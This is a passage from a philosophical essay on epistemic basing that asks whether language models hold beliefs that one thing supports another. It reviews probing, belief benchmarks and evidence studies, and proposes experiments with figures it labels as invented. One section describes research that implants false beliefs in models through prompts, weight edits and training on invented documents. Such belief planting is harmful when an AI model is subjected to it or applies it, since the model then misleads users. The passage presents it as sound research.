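Smithies thinks that these repairs don't fit together. Intuitions can stop the regress because they are conscious experiences that need no justification. Quick inferences involve no such experience, which is why Boghossian appeals to tacit states, but a mere disposition to have an intuition doesn't justify anything. Boghossian might reply that a tacit taking gets its authority from an earlier intuition, much as the phone user's habit comes from instructions she once read. This might work for an adult's use of modus ponens, but it won't help with a toddler who never had the intuition.

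Smithies also doubts that the tennis player acts without inference. The player forms the intention to hit a backhand *now* because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and this looks like an inference too fast to be conscious.

More importantly, Smithies questions the order of explanation. He grants that reflective adults usually believe, at least dispositionally, that their premises support their conclusions. But to test an argument, we sometimes suppose that its premises are true and see whether we are inclined to accept the conclusion. In such cases, we may believe that the premises support the conclusion only because we are already disposed to infer it, in which case the belief doesn't guide the disposition.

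McHugh and Way think that inferring P from R requires *treating* R as if it supported P, but not taking R to support P. Only taking involves representing R as supporting P. The main evidence against them is that it seems very strange for someone to conclude from her horoscope that she will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. If inference always involved a supporting belief, she would be contradicting herself. McHugh and Way answer that she is irrational even without such a belief, because she is going wrong by her own standards. They accept the weaker principle that inferring P from R *commits* a person to R's supporting P, so that she is irrational if she makes the inference while denying that R supports P or suspending judgement about it.

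This principle fits the gardener well. He suspends judgement about the tunnels, so he is irrational if they are still his reason. The toddler has never considered what the sound of a door shows, so the principle gives no ground for criticising her. Leite could object that the gardener seems worse than irrational, since we can hardly imagine him. But McHugh and Way suggest that there may be limits to how irrational anyone can be, which would also explain why he is so hard to imagine. So the gardener's case, which made the supporting belief look necessary, may show only that a rational adult needs one once the question has come up.

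### Rules built into the system

If inference doesn't require a representation of support, something else has to distinguish it from one thought's merely causing another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that inference follows rules built into a system's architecture, which the system doesn't have to store among its beliefs. A mind with modus ponens built in goes from "R" and "if R then P" to "P". They call this a bare inferential transition and argue that it is enough for implicit taking. Explicit taking needs a "rich" transition, which the person is also disposed to endorse. Carroll's regress doesn't start, because the mind doesn't add the rule to its premises.

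They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if R then P" for two and a half seconds, and then R for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they weren't aware of it. Seeing R made P easier to process. A hidden P did not make R easier to process, even though the sentence had mentioned both. People therefore seem to have made the valid inference automatically but not the invalid one. In a study by Handley and colleagues, people judged either whether a conclusion followed logically or whether it was believable. Valid arguments for absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy, disrupted judgements of believability but hardly affected judgements of logic.

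Both results suggest that fast, automatic thinking can be sensitive to logical form. They don't show whether the rule is built in or tacitly believed, since either could produce these effects. A built-in rule is the simpler explanation, though, and doesn't need another rule to apply it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't count every regular transition as an inference. A psychology experiment might train someone to think of the sun exploding whenever she thinks of the American president. Learning that the two are unrelated won't break this association, although repeatedly encountering one without the other may. Inferences, however, respond to evidence. Someone who discovers that bananas are red will stop concluding that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require the built-in rule to be a logical one, which applies whatever the subject matter. A system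 built to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule, but not making an inference.

Boghossian thinks that automatic processes of this kind can't be the whole of reasoning. If conclusions simply came to us, full rationality would require us to ask whether to endorse them, and we could answer only by reasoning in a way that we could follow from beginning to end. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that their account doesn't address justification, so part of the disagreement is over which process should be called "inference". But a theory of basing is supposed to help explain when beliefs are justified, so anyone who uses their account for this purpose will have to add something about which built-in transitions are good.

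### Built-in rules and the rash

Applying these views to a language model extends them. Suppose the rash did lead the model to answer B, a drug reaction, because training adjusted its weights so that a rash after a new drug makes this answer more likely. Someone who thinks built-in rules are enough can say the answer is based on the rash, even if the model has no beliefs about what rashes show.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own account is stricter because it requires a logical rule, and a rule about rashes, like one about rain, is not logical. The model would have to combine the rash with a stored generalisation, such as that a rash soon after a new drug is a reaction to it, and apply a rule that works for any subject matter. Ye accepts "if R then P" as a supporting belief, so this generalisation is close to being one, although here it would serve as a premise. On the strict account, then,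 the model would need something like a belief about rashes, but not a belief about logic.

A looser version would drop the restriction to logic and require only that the transition respond to evidence. An experimenter could remove the professor's hint, which alone might produce answer B, and add that the new drug has never been known to cause a rash. If the model then stopped diagnosing a drug reaction, its transition would be more like the inference about bananas than the association between the president and the sun. A defender would still have to say how much responsiveness is enough. The plover is more responsive than the frog, and a model might respond to some kinds of counterevidence and ignore others.

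Those who think that built-in rules are not enough will group the model with the toddler. Ye would presumably say that the rash merely causes the answer. Leite might allow the model some lesser status, as he does for young children. But unlike the toddler, the model can write fluently about what is evidence for what. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, says that simple robots can't reason because they can't ask themselves how propositions are connected and let the answer guide what they believe. A language model can at least write out such a question, and an answer to it, in its chain of thought.

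Boghossian excludes machines for another reason. He says we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at most the people who design, build or use them. Smithies's reply to the same argument about toddlers seems to work here too. We don't hold a toddler responsible for choosing chocolate ice cream, but she can still choose it for the reason that she likes it. If so, the fact that nobody blames a model for a bad diagnosis doesn't settle whether it had a reason for it. For those who require a supporting belief, that depends on whether the model believes that a rash of this kind is evidence of a drug reaction, not just on whether it can write that sentence.

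## Can a language model believe that one thing supports another?

A language model can write that a rash after a new drug is evidence of a drug reaction. But a printed leaflet can contain the same sentence, and a leaflet has no beliefs. So we need some idea of what else a model must have before we can say it believes this.

In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues reject as too simple the argument that models know things and must therefore believe them. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn which animals have passed from their tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. They say that a belief is defective if it is false, but that there is nothing wrong with imagining you are the head chef of a French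 restaurant when you aren't.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, seems to set a standard other than truth. An internal state meets this standard if it helps to predict the text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that better than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that a model with only this training has beliefs. But most models that people talk to have been trained further, with human raters rewarding some answers over others. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for.

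For beliefs about what supports what, a lot then depends on what the raters notice. Checking whether a symptom really supports a diagnosis is harder than checking the capital of France, and raters may reward an explanation because it sounds convincing. Persuasiveness would then be at least part of the standard for the model's states about evidence. However, human beliefs have a mixed history too. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that people are partly products of a process that maximises reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains. They use this against the claim that a system trained to predict text can't be tracking the truth, but it also suggests that a model's training won't by itself settle which of its states are beliefs.

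### Four conditions on a belief

Decision theorists often infer what people believe from the bets they accept. A language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model instead, for tags that mark sentences as true or false and that the model uses in producing text. Researchers look for such tags with probes, which are separate programs that try to detect some property from a model's activations, much as a scientist might try to tell from a brain scan whether somebody believes a statement.

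If a probe finds a promising pattern, Herrmann and Levinstein would judge it by how well it satisfies four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They discuss representations of truth in general, so applying the conditions to the claim that R supports P extends their account.

*Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions we would expect the model to get right, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Otherwise, the supposed beliefs wouldn't help explain why the model performs well. For beliefs about support, the questions could include whether red litmus is a sign of acid and whether limp lettuce is a sign of a good football season. But a probe can score well by picking up something that merely coincides with truth in the test set, such as being easy to verify online. Support coincides with even more such properties. In most examples that come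 to mind, R and P are both true, and people often mention them together. A good test set would therefore need pairs that people often mention together without one supporting the other, such as storks and births, and cases where R supports a false P, such as fingerprints that point to an innocent man. We also have to know the right answers, which excludes disputed cases, including many questions about evidence on which doctors disagree.

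*Coherence* requires that the readings be logically consistent and stay the same when sentences are rephrased. A probe that finds that the model believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also find that it believes the dog is to the left of the cup. Existing methods have failed simpler tests. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that classified sentences very accurately, but Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work that the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences.

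Supporting beliefs have a logic of their own. On a common definition, R supports P when P is more probable given R than without it:

Pr(P | R) > Pr(P)

It follows that R makes not-P *less* probable, so a model that takes the rash to support a drug reaction should also take it to count against there being no drug reaction. But support doesn't combine as truth does. Joining two true sentences with "and" always gives a true sentence, whereas the rash may support the diagnosis even if the rash together with the fact that it appeared a week before the first dose does not. A probe that detects truth correctly may therefore be unreliable for detecting support.

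*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. There is some evidence that this fails even for truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because without it we wouldn't know where to look for a belief on a new topic. The theories of basing don't require it. A gardener's brain may store what he knows about tunnels quite differently from what he knows about fingerprints, and he can still have supporting beliefs about both.

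*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation in deciding what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. A researcher alters the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation. A researcher could run the same test on the belief that a rash after a new drug is a sign of a drug reaction. But the model might use this representation only when a student quizzes it about rashes, and never when it makes a diagnosis. It would then have the supporting belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, but the belief would play no part in its diagnoses, just as Miss Not's belief about the fingerprints played no part in her verdict.

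### How strong is the case for beliefs in models?

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their conditions. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street consider the more specific idea that models have credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might explain how a model can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, but so might a grasp of statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street count the success of probes as some evidence, because it shows that a model's activations carry information about what is true. But that information need not belong to a belief, since a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. And a state that does represent something as true need not come with a degree of confidence. So they find it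 plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive.

They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences work. Researchers ask the model how confident it is, or count how often it gives the same answer, or look at the probabilities it assigns to tokens such as "True". A user's settings can distort the count. One setting is the temperature T, which controls how strongly the program favours the likelier tokens. If the model gives token *k* a score *x*ₖ, the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

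*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/T)

Suppose we ask a model whether the rash supports the diagnosis, and at a temperature of 1 it would answer "yes" 75 per cent of the time and "no" 25 per cent. It would answer "yes" 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 63 per cent at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature changes these percentages without making the model any more or less confident. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be the right one for measuring credence. Using it would remove this distortion, but we would still need a reason to think that the frequency of "yes" reflects a credence at all.

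Grzankowski and Keeling also worked with colleagues on a more permissive paper. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to two common ways of debunking the idea that models have minds. One is to point to odd failures. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and some gave the stock answer to a riddle about a surgeon, that she is the boy's mother, even when the riddle stated that the surgeon was a man. The paper replies that a failure may have a more local explanation. A model receives "strawberry" as a few chunks and not as letters, so its difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make slips like the one about the surgeon. Many will tell you how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

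The other debunking argument is that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete. We can explain someone's behaviour by her neurons without denying that she also acts on her beliefs. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also itself a simple exercise in logic. They conclude that we may attribute beliefs to models by default, if we understand beliefs in an undemanding way and have no special reason to withhold them.

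This is a good answer to people who think that knowing how models work settles the question. But it supports only a presumption that the model has the supporting belief, and that presumption rests on the model's talking as if it did. How much the presumption helps also depends on the theory of basing. An undemanding view might count the model as believing that R supports P if that is a useful interpretation of what it writes. Setiya's account could perhaps accept such a belief, because it requires only that the person have it. Ye's account requires the supporting belief to cause R to have its effect, and it is harder to see how a useful interpretation could do that. Her account requires something in the model that affects what it does with the rash.

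### Beliefs about rashes and beliefs about oneself

If a language model can believe that Paris is north of Madrid, or that one medicine is safer than another, it should also be able to believe that one thing supports another. As Leite remarks, a belief that one thing is evidence for another need not refer to anyone's beliefs. The belief that a rash is evidence of a drug reaction relates rashes to drug reactions, much as the belief about Paris and Madrid relates two cities. Support depends on background facts and comes in degrees, but so does the safety of one medicine relative to another.

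Theories that require a belief about oneself are more demanding. Audi, for example, requires a disposition to attribute one's belief to one's reasons, which comes close to the explanatory belief. To have this disposition, a model would need to represent its own states as well as rashes and drugs.

There is some evidence that models carry information about their own states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model that passes its text through the same layers repeatedly. The study used a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct in 412 responses that had not stated one after 48 tokens. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the probe ranked the correct one higher about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Surface features of the text gave 52 per cent, and a classifier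 that read the words of the prompt and the response so far reached 64 per cent. Across different questions, however, the activations didn't outperform every method that used only the visible text.

But the experimenter's probe made these predictions. The model's activations might carry information about its chances of being right as tracks in snow carry information about animals, without any belief being involved. To have a belief about itself, the model would have to use the information as a belief, for example by checking its work when an error seemed likely. Even then, the belief would be about whether the model was right, whereas Audi's condition concerns *why* the model holds its original belief.

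The best-known tests of how models handle talk of belief concern other people's beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation (KaBLE), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 sentences, half true and half false. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Across 15 models, accuracy was 54.4 per cent for false first-person beliefs and 80.7 per cent for false beliefs attributed to a third person, such as Mary.

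A later version covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the newer ones were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. Individual models varied widely. In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Dolan (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Newer models recognised about 95 per cent of false beliefs held by a third person, so it would be odd if they did not understand that a user could hold one too.

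Nguyen and Salim (2026) have a better explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*. They gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models and varied the verb. Accuracy on true claims ranged from 50 points higher than on false claims for "I vaguely remember" to 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". About 43 per cent of the sampled chains of thought consisted mainly of checking whether X was true. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time when they did this and 75.8 per cent of the time when they did not.

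Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. When they required fact-checking, accuracy fell to 37.2 per cent. So the models could often do the task but tended to answer whether X was true instead. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, which may behave differently.

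In these questions, "I" refers to the user, so the results give little evidence about whether a model has beliefs about itself, and even less about whether it has supporting beliefs. A doctor who kept correcting her patients' opinions when asked to write them down could still know exactly what a rash indicates. It is also not clear that beliefs about beliefs need a separate mechanism. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examined how models keep a story character's belief separate from the facts of the story, and found that a belief about another belief reuses the same internal slot as a simple belief. However, tracking characters in a story is different from tracking oneself, so the finding may not apply to a model's beliefs about itself.

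KaBLE gives us a reason to be careful with the obvious test for a supporting belief, asking the model. A model that answers "is X true?" when the user asked "do I believe X?" might also answer "is P true?" when we ask whether R supports P.

### What a grasp of support might consist in

When we say that a model "knows" a rash is a sign of a drug reaction, we could have at least three things in mind:

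- *A readiness to conclude*: given R, the model tends to answer P.
- *A readiness to affirm*: asked whether R supports P, the model says that it does.
- *A representation of the support*: the model has the general connection stored in its weights, or its activations register the connection in this case.

People can have some of these without the others. The toddler who says "Dada!" when she hears the door is ready to conclude that her father is home, but she couldn't affirm that the sound is evidence of it. Miss Not affirms that the fingerprints point to Mansour, though they play no part in her conclusion. Someone may also know what the fingerprints show but refuse to tell anyone. Similarly, developers might train a model to decline medical questions without removing what it has learned about medicine.

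A readiness to conclude isn't enough for Ye. A readiness to affirm is better evidence, but training on medical text could produce the right sentence without giving the model anything that it uses elsewhere. A representation that met Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions would be the best candidate for the supporting belief. A stored representation might be enough, since we don't think a doctor stops believing in drug reactions when she stops thinking about them. But it could affect this patient's diagnosis only by changing the activations that lead to that diagnosis.

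Studies of how models respond to evidence mostly measure the readiness to conclude. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old models by now, questions together with various passages and recorded their answers and how confident they said they were. On science questions, GPT-3.5 gave these results:

| Passage | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
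|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% |
| Good evidence for the right answer | 0.943 | 84.1% |
| A passage that belonged to another question | 0.714 | 53.0% |
| Evidence altered to conflict with the right answer | 0.827 | 57.2% |
| The right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 0.835 | 85.4% |

Good evidence made the model more confident, as it should. An irrelevant passage doesn't change the probability of P, so it should leave confidence unchanged, but confidence dropped by almost 14 points. The model evidently responds to something about the passage other than its support for the answer. Perhaps an unhelpful passage makes a question look harder.

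The last row is more interesting for theories of basing. In these passages, somebody reaches the right answer by, for example, guessing or vaguely remembering it. The model's answers improved as much as they did with good evidence, yet its stated confidence was slightly lower than with no passage. So the model apparently relied on the passage, and if its stated confidence reflects a judgement about support, it did so without judging that the passage supported the answer. However, Kim and colleagues found a small rise in confidence when they measured it by token probabilities or repeated sampling, so the mismatch may be limited to stated confidence.

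One limitation of the study is that it records the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and that answer can change with the passage. On school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.931, while the share of correct answers fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. We would expect higher confidence if faulty working had convinced the model of a different answer. To find out whether a model treats R as support for P, we have to measure its confidence in the same P throughout.

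*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models a scientific hypothesis with no evidence and asks for its probability, then adds up to 16 pieces of evidence and tracks how the probability changes. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting evidence, lowered it after refuting evidence and barely moved it after inconclusive evidence. The models were worse at judging *how much* a piece of evidence should count. On a scale where 1 is correct, they ranged from 0.13 for a version of Qwen3 to 0.89 for IbisO, both answering without a chain of thought, with the leading commercial models in between. They also shared some mistakes. On questions about links between genes and traits, all of them gave more weight than experts did to indirect evidence about the same genetic variant.

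These results make it hard to maintain that models only track which words go together, since evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it will share much of their vocabulary. The results are consistent with a model having supporting beliefs of moderate quality, but also with it having only a well-trained disposition to draw conclusions from evidence. The piping plover adjusts to evidence about which animals are harmless, presumably without believing that the evidence supports anything.

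*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a simpler set-up to separate what a model predicts from how much evidence supports the prediction. A prompt describes a coin and asks for the next outcome, and other versions add 8, 16 or 32 new flips, mostly with a quarter or three quarters of them heads. Two descriptions might lead to the same prediction at first, but the new flips might change one prediction faster than the other. This method would be useful for testing Tolliver's definition of basing, which depends on how sure someone is of her own estimate. We could test how easily new evidence moves a model's estimate of P, with and without R, instead of asking the model for a number.

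### Support and truth inside the model

To find out whether a model represents support, researchers have to look at its activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) did this for the strictest kind of support, where the premises logically guarantee the conclusion. An argument can be valid with an absurd conclusion or invalid with a true one. The study had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge whether arguments were valid and whether statements were true, and plotted its activations in three dimensions. In the later layers, the direction from "invalid" to "valid" ran roughly parallel to the direction from "false" to "true". When the model wrote a chain of thought first, the groups of activations were more distinct and its judgements were more accurate.

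One interpretation is that the model doesn't fully separate "P follows from R" from "P is true". If the rash merely makes P seem true to the model, and this leads the model to state that the rash supports P, then the supporting belief would come from the diagnosis and couldn't help to produce it. This order could be compatible with Korcz's doxastic route, which requires the belief that P to contribute to the supporting belief.

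Less worryingly, some of the shared direction might reflect that the model was about to give a favourable verdict of any sort. The study grouped the activations by the model's own verdicts, and "valid" and "true" are both favourable. Researchers could check this by having the model answer "yes" when an argument is *invalid* and seeing whether the direction flips. Validity can also interfere with people's judgements of what is believable, as in the study by Handley and colleagues, so the confusion doesn't by itself disqualify a model from having supporting beliefs. But it makes those beliefs harder to find, because a probe for support may be detecting belief in P instead.

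### Telling a model that its judgement is impaired

Ye's example of a detective who learns that somebody may have drugged his coffee suggests another way to look for a supporting belief, from the outside. Ye is concerned with what the detective is justified in believing, not what he will go on to believe. The following test adapts her argument to check whether a model's affirmation that R supports P changes together with its move from R to P, a question she doesn't discuss.

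An experimenter would tell the model that its current version has a fault that makes it misjudge what symptoms show, and that it can't notice when this happens. The warning must not mention rashes. If the experimenter said that rashes often have other causes, the model would have ordinary medical evidence against the diagnosis, and any system that responds to evidence should then change its answer.

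She would then measure two things in separate sessions, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. In some sessions, she would ask whether a rash after a new drug supports a diagnosis of a drug reaction. In others, she would give the model the patient's history and ask for the diagnosis. She would include the rash in only half of these histories, because the model may answer B for other reasons, such as the professor's hint. The difference the rash makes to the model's answers measures the move from R to P.

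Here are some invented figures, each out of 100 sessions:

| | Affirms the support | Answers B with the rash | Answers B without it | Difference made by the rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95 | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| After the warning, case 1 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| After the warning, case 2 | 40 | 80 | 35 | 45 |

In case 1, the model becomes less willing to say that the rash supports the diagnosis, and it also relies less on the rash. We would expect this if both depended on a belief that the rash supports the diagnosis, and the warning had weakened that belief. In case 2, the model stops saying that the rash supports the diagnosis but goes on diagnosing as before. Either its earlier statements never expressed a belief, or it has lost the belief but is still influenced by the rash, like the detective who can't stop believing in Jack's guilt.

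But Case 1 has other explanations. The warning might make the model more hesitant about everything. To check, the experimenter could warn it that its *arithmetic* is unreliable, which should not change the rash's influence. Or the model might treat the warning as a request to play a faulty assistant. To test this, the experimenter could tell it that some other model misjudges symptoms. If the figures fell just as far, the cause would be the wording rather than anything the model had concluded about itself.

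Ye exempts our acceptance of modus ponens from this kind of defeat, so the experimenter could try one more comparison. They could add to the prompt that doctors in this clinic record any rash within a week of a new drug as a drug reaction, and ask what the doctors will record for this patient. The model would then only need to apply that rule. If the warning reduced the model's reliance on the rash as much here as in the ordinary diagnosis, the reduction would again look like general caution.

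If nothing changes, we learn little, because the model may have a supporting belief and keep it despite the warning, as a stubborn detective would.

Even a clear result in case 1 wouldn't prove Ye right about basing. As with the detective, a dispositional theorist can appeal to a broad habit, here one of assessing symptoms. The model's affirmations and diagnoses could both come from this habit, in which case they would fall together without either depending on the other.

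## Does the supporting belief do any work in producing the answer?

A warning about impaired judgement affects a model's supporting belief only indirectly, and it may change much else. A more direct test would be to add or remove the supporting belief and check whether this changes how the rash affects the model's answer. On Ye's theory, R must cause the belief that P, and the belief that R supports P must explain why R has this effect. R should therefore make a large difference to the answer if the model has the supporting belief, and little or no difference if it doesn't. Ye doesn't propose an experiment, so the test below extends her theory.

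### A two-by-two test

An experimenter gives a model many copies of the patient's history. Half of them mention the rash after the new drug (R) and half leave it out. Within each half, she arranges for the model to accept that such a rash supports a drug reaction in some sessions and not in others. She keeps everything else the same, including the professor's hint, and counts how often the model answers B, a drug reaction (P). This gives her four rates, from which she can calculate an interaction:

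interaction = (both − belief only) − (R only − neither)

The first bracket is the effect of R on a model that has the supporting belief. The second is the effect of R on a model that lacks it. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Neither | R only | Belief only | Both | Effect of R with the belief | Effect of R without it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 80% | 59 points | 2 points | 57 points |
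| Model 2 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |

Model 1 fits Ye's theory. The rash hardly affects its answers unless it also accepts that the rash supports the diagnosis. The supporting belief also has almost no effect by itself, which makes sense because it is irrelevant to a patient without a rash. But Model 1 answers B about 21 per cent of the time without any rash, so we can't say that every B in the "both" column is based on the rash.

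In Model 2, the rash adds 30 points whether or not the model has the supporting belief. The belief adds 15 points whether or not there is a rash, perhaps because a model that has just learned something about drug reactions is more likely to diagnose one. The rash causes some of the answers, but the supporting belief doesn't explain why, so on Ye's theory those answers are not based on the rash.

This wouldn't be evidence against her theory, because the theory is about what basing is, not how often models do it. The same answers are classified differently under other theories. On Korcz's causal route, Model 2's answers could count as based on the rash, as long as the rash is an internal cause and the model hasn't rejected it. On Setiya's account, the answers in the "both" column are based on the rash for both models, because each model has the required belief and the interaction is irrelevant.

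An interaction of zero also doesn't quite prove that the supporting belief plays no part in producing the answer. Someone who is using a map to find her way might do just as well from memory if she lost it, but she is still using the map. Model 2 could likewise rely on its supporting belief when it has one, and otherwise fall back on a habit of the same strength. But the habit is unlikely to match the belief exactly for every symptom, so this explanation becomes less likely if the experimenter tests many symptoms and the interaction is zero for each.

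She also needs a lot of runs. With 100 runs in each column, the 95 per cent margin of error on Model 2's interaction is about 18 points, and with 1,000 it falls to about 6.

### Percentages and log-odds

A rise from 50 to 60 per cent and a rise from 89 to 99 per cent are both 10 points, but the second all but eliminates the other answers. Statisticians often use log-odds to reflect this. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and changes faster and faster as the rate approaches 0 or 100. The same invented results look like this:

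| | Neither | R only | Belief only | Both | Effect of R with the belief | Effect of R without it | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1.39 | −1.27 | −1.32 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 0.12 | 2.59 |
| Model 2 | −1.39 | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.39 | −0.15 |

Model 1's interaction is still large. Model 2 now has a small negative one, because the rash multiplies the odds of answer B by 4 without the supporting belief and by about 3.4 with it. The last rate would have to be about 68 per cent instead of 65 for the interaction to be zero on this scale.

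The choice of scale can matter much more than this. Suppose a third model's rates are 2, 10, 10 and 38 per cent. The interaction is 20 in percentage points but almost exactly zero in log-odds, so only the first looks like decent support for the claim that the belief explains the rash's effect.

There is a reason to prefer log-odds when a model answers with a single token. At a temperature of 1, raising the model's score for the token "B" by a fixed amount, with the other scores unchanged, raises the log-odds of "B" by the same amount. So if the rash and the supporting belief each added a fixed amount to that score, whether or not the other was present, there would be no interaction in log-odds but there could be a sizeable one in percentages. The third model may be like this. The reason no longer applies if the model writes a chain of thought first, because the rate is then an average over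 many different chains.

If R makes no difference without the supporting belief and some difference with it, there will be an interaction on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order. Model 1 comes close to this pattern, which is also the one Ye's theory most naturally predicts, so the experimenter should look for it before worrying about the size of the interaction.

### Giving a model a supporting belief

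The hard part is changing what the model believes about the rash. The experimenter could state the link in the prompt, train the model further on documents that assert it, or alter the model's activations directly.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of getting a model to accept false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They wrote convincing prompts, edited the model's weights to change particular facts, and trained the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To see whether the claim influenced other tasks, they had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

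The prompts and the documents both influenced the model's answers on these tasks, while the editing technique mostly failed. The prompted model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it for four turns, or when it was instructed to answer according to what it actually believed. The model trained on documents usually kept to the claim unless the claim was absurd. This suggests that a sentence in the prompt can make a model behave as if it had a supporting belief, but that training on documents is more likely to give it that belief.

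Most of these claims described the world rather than linking a reason to a conclusion. The closest to a link was a false law of gravity, on which the force weakens with the cube of the distance, because a reasoner can use such a law to infer a force from a distance. Slocum and colleagues report that the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An experimenter who only asked the model about the supporting belief could therefore conclude that the belief was missing even though the model was relying on it. She should also check whether the model uses the link in tasks other than the diagnosis.

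The gravity example is also a reason not to use the rash. The claim that new drugs can cause rashes presumably appears many times in models' training data, so training them to deny it would probably produce a fragile belief. An invented link would be better, such as an itchy left elbow being an early sign of a reaction to a made-up drug. The implanted claims that most resembled genuine knowledge inside the model were about events after its original training data ended, so there was no earlier belief to overcome.

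Documents that assert a link also repeatedly mention R and P together. The model might associate itchy elbows with the drug without believing that one is a sign of the other, much as someone might learn to think of the sun whenever she thinks of the president. To check, the experimenter could train a second copy on documents that mention the two together just as often but report that doctors looked for a connection and found none. If the second copy showed the same interaction, the association would be enough to explain it.

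Altering activations carries a different risk. An experimenter who tries to switch on the belief that R supports P might cause the model to conclude P directly. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, recounts a similar case from George Pappas. A volunteer wired to a machine is working out where a puzzle piece goes. Just before he finishes, technicians induce in him the correct belief about where it fits. He has good reasons for this belief, but Moore denies that it is properly based on them, because the technicians produced it. The "belief only" column would reveal such an effect in the model, because the model would then answer B even for patients without the symptom.

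Slocum and colleagues show that implanted beliefs can guide later reasoning, but they didn't vary whether a separate reason was present, so their results can't show whether the reason's effect depends on the belief. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) came closer to the full design by comparing models' behaviour with and without a cue in the prompt, both before and after training on documents that made the cue credible. The cue's effect mostly grew after training. However, they mainly measured what the models did, and an action can depend on a model's goals as well as on whether it believes P.

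### Is the link one more premise?

Even if the experimenter finds an interaction of 57 points and rules out mere association, she can't conclude that the supporting belief plays the part Ye gives it. The model might be using "if there is a rash, it is a drug reaction" as a premise. This premise and the rash lead to the diagnosis only together, so the results would be the same.

They would also be the same on the joint-causation theory that Ye rejects, if the model needs both R and the supporting belief to reach P. An interaction would appear even in two cases where the heat is not the person's reason. In Ye's counterexample to the joint-causation theory, the man in the hot room would stay calm and dry if he lacked either of the two thoughts that excite him. In the other case, the nervous lecturer wouldn't dread hot rooms without her supporting belief.

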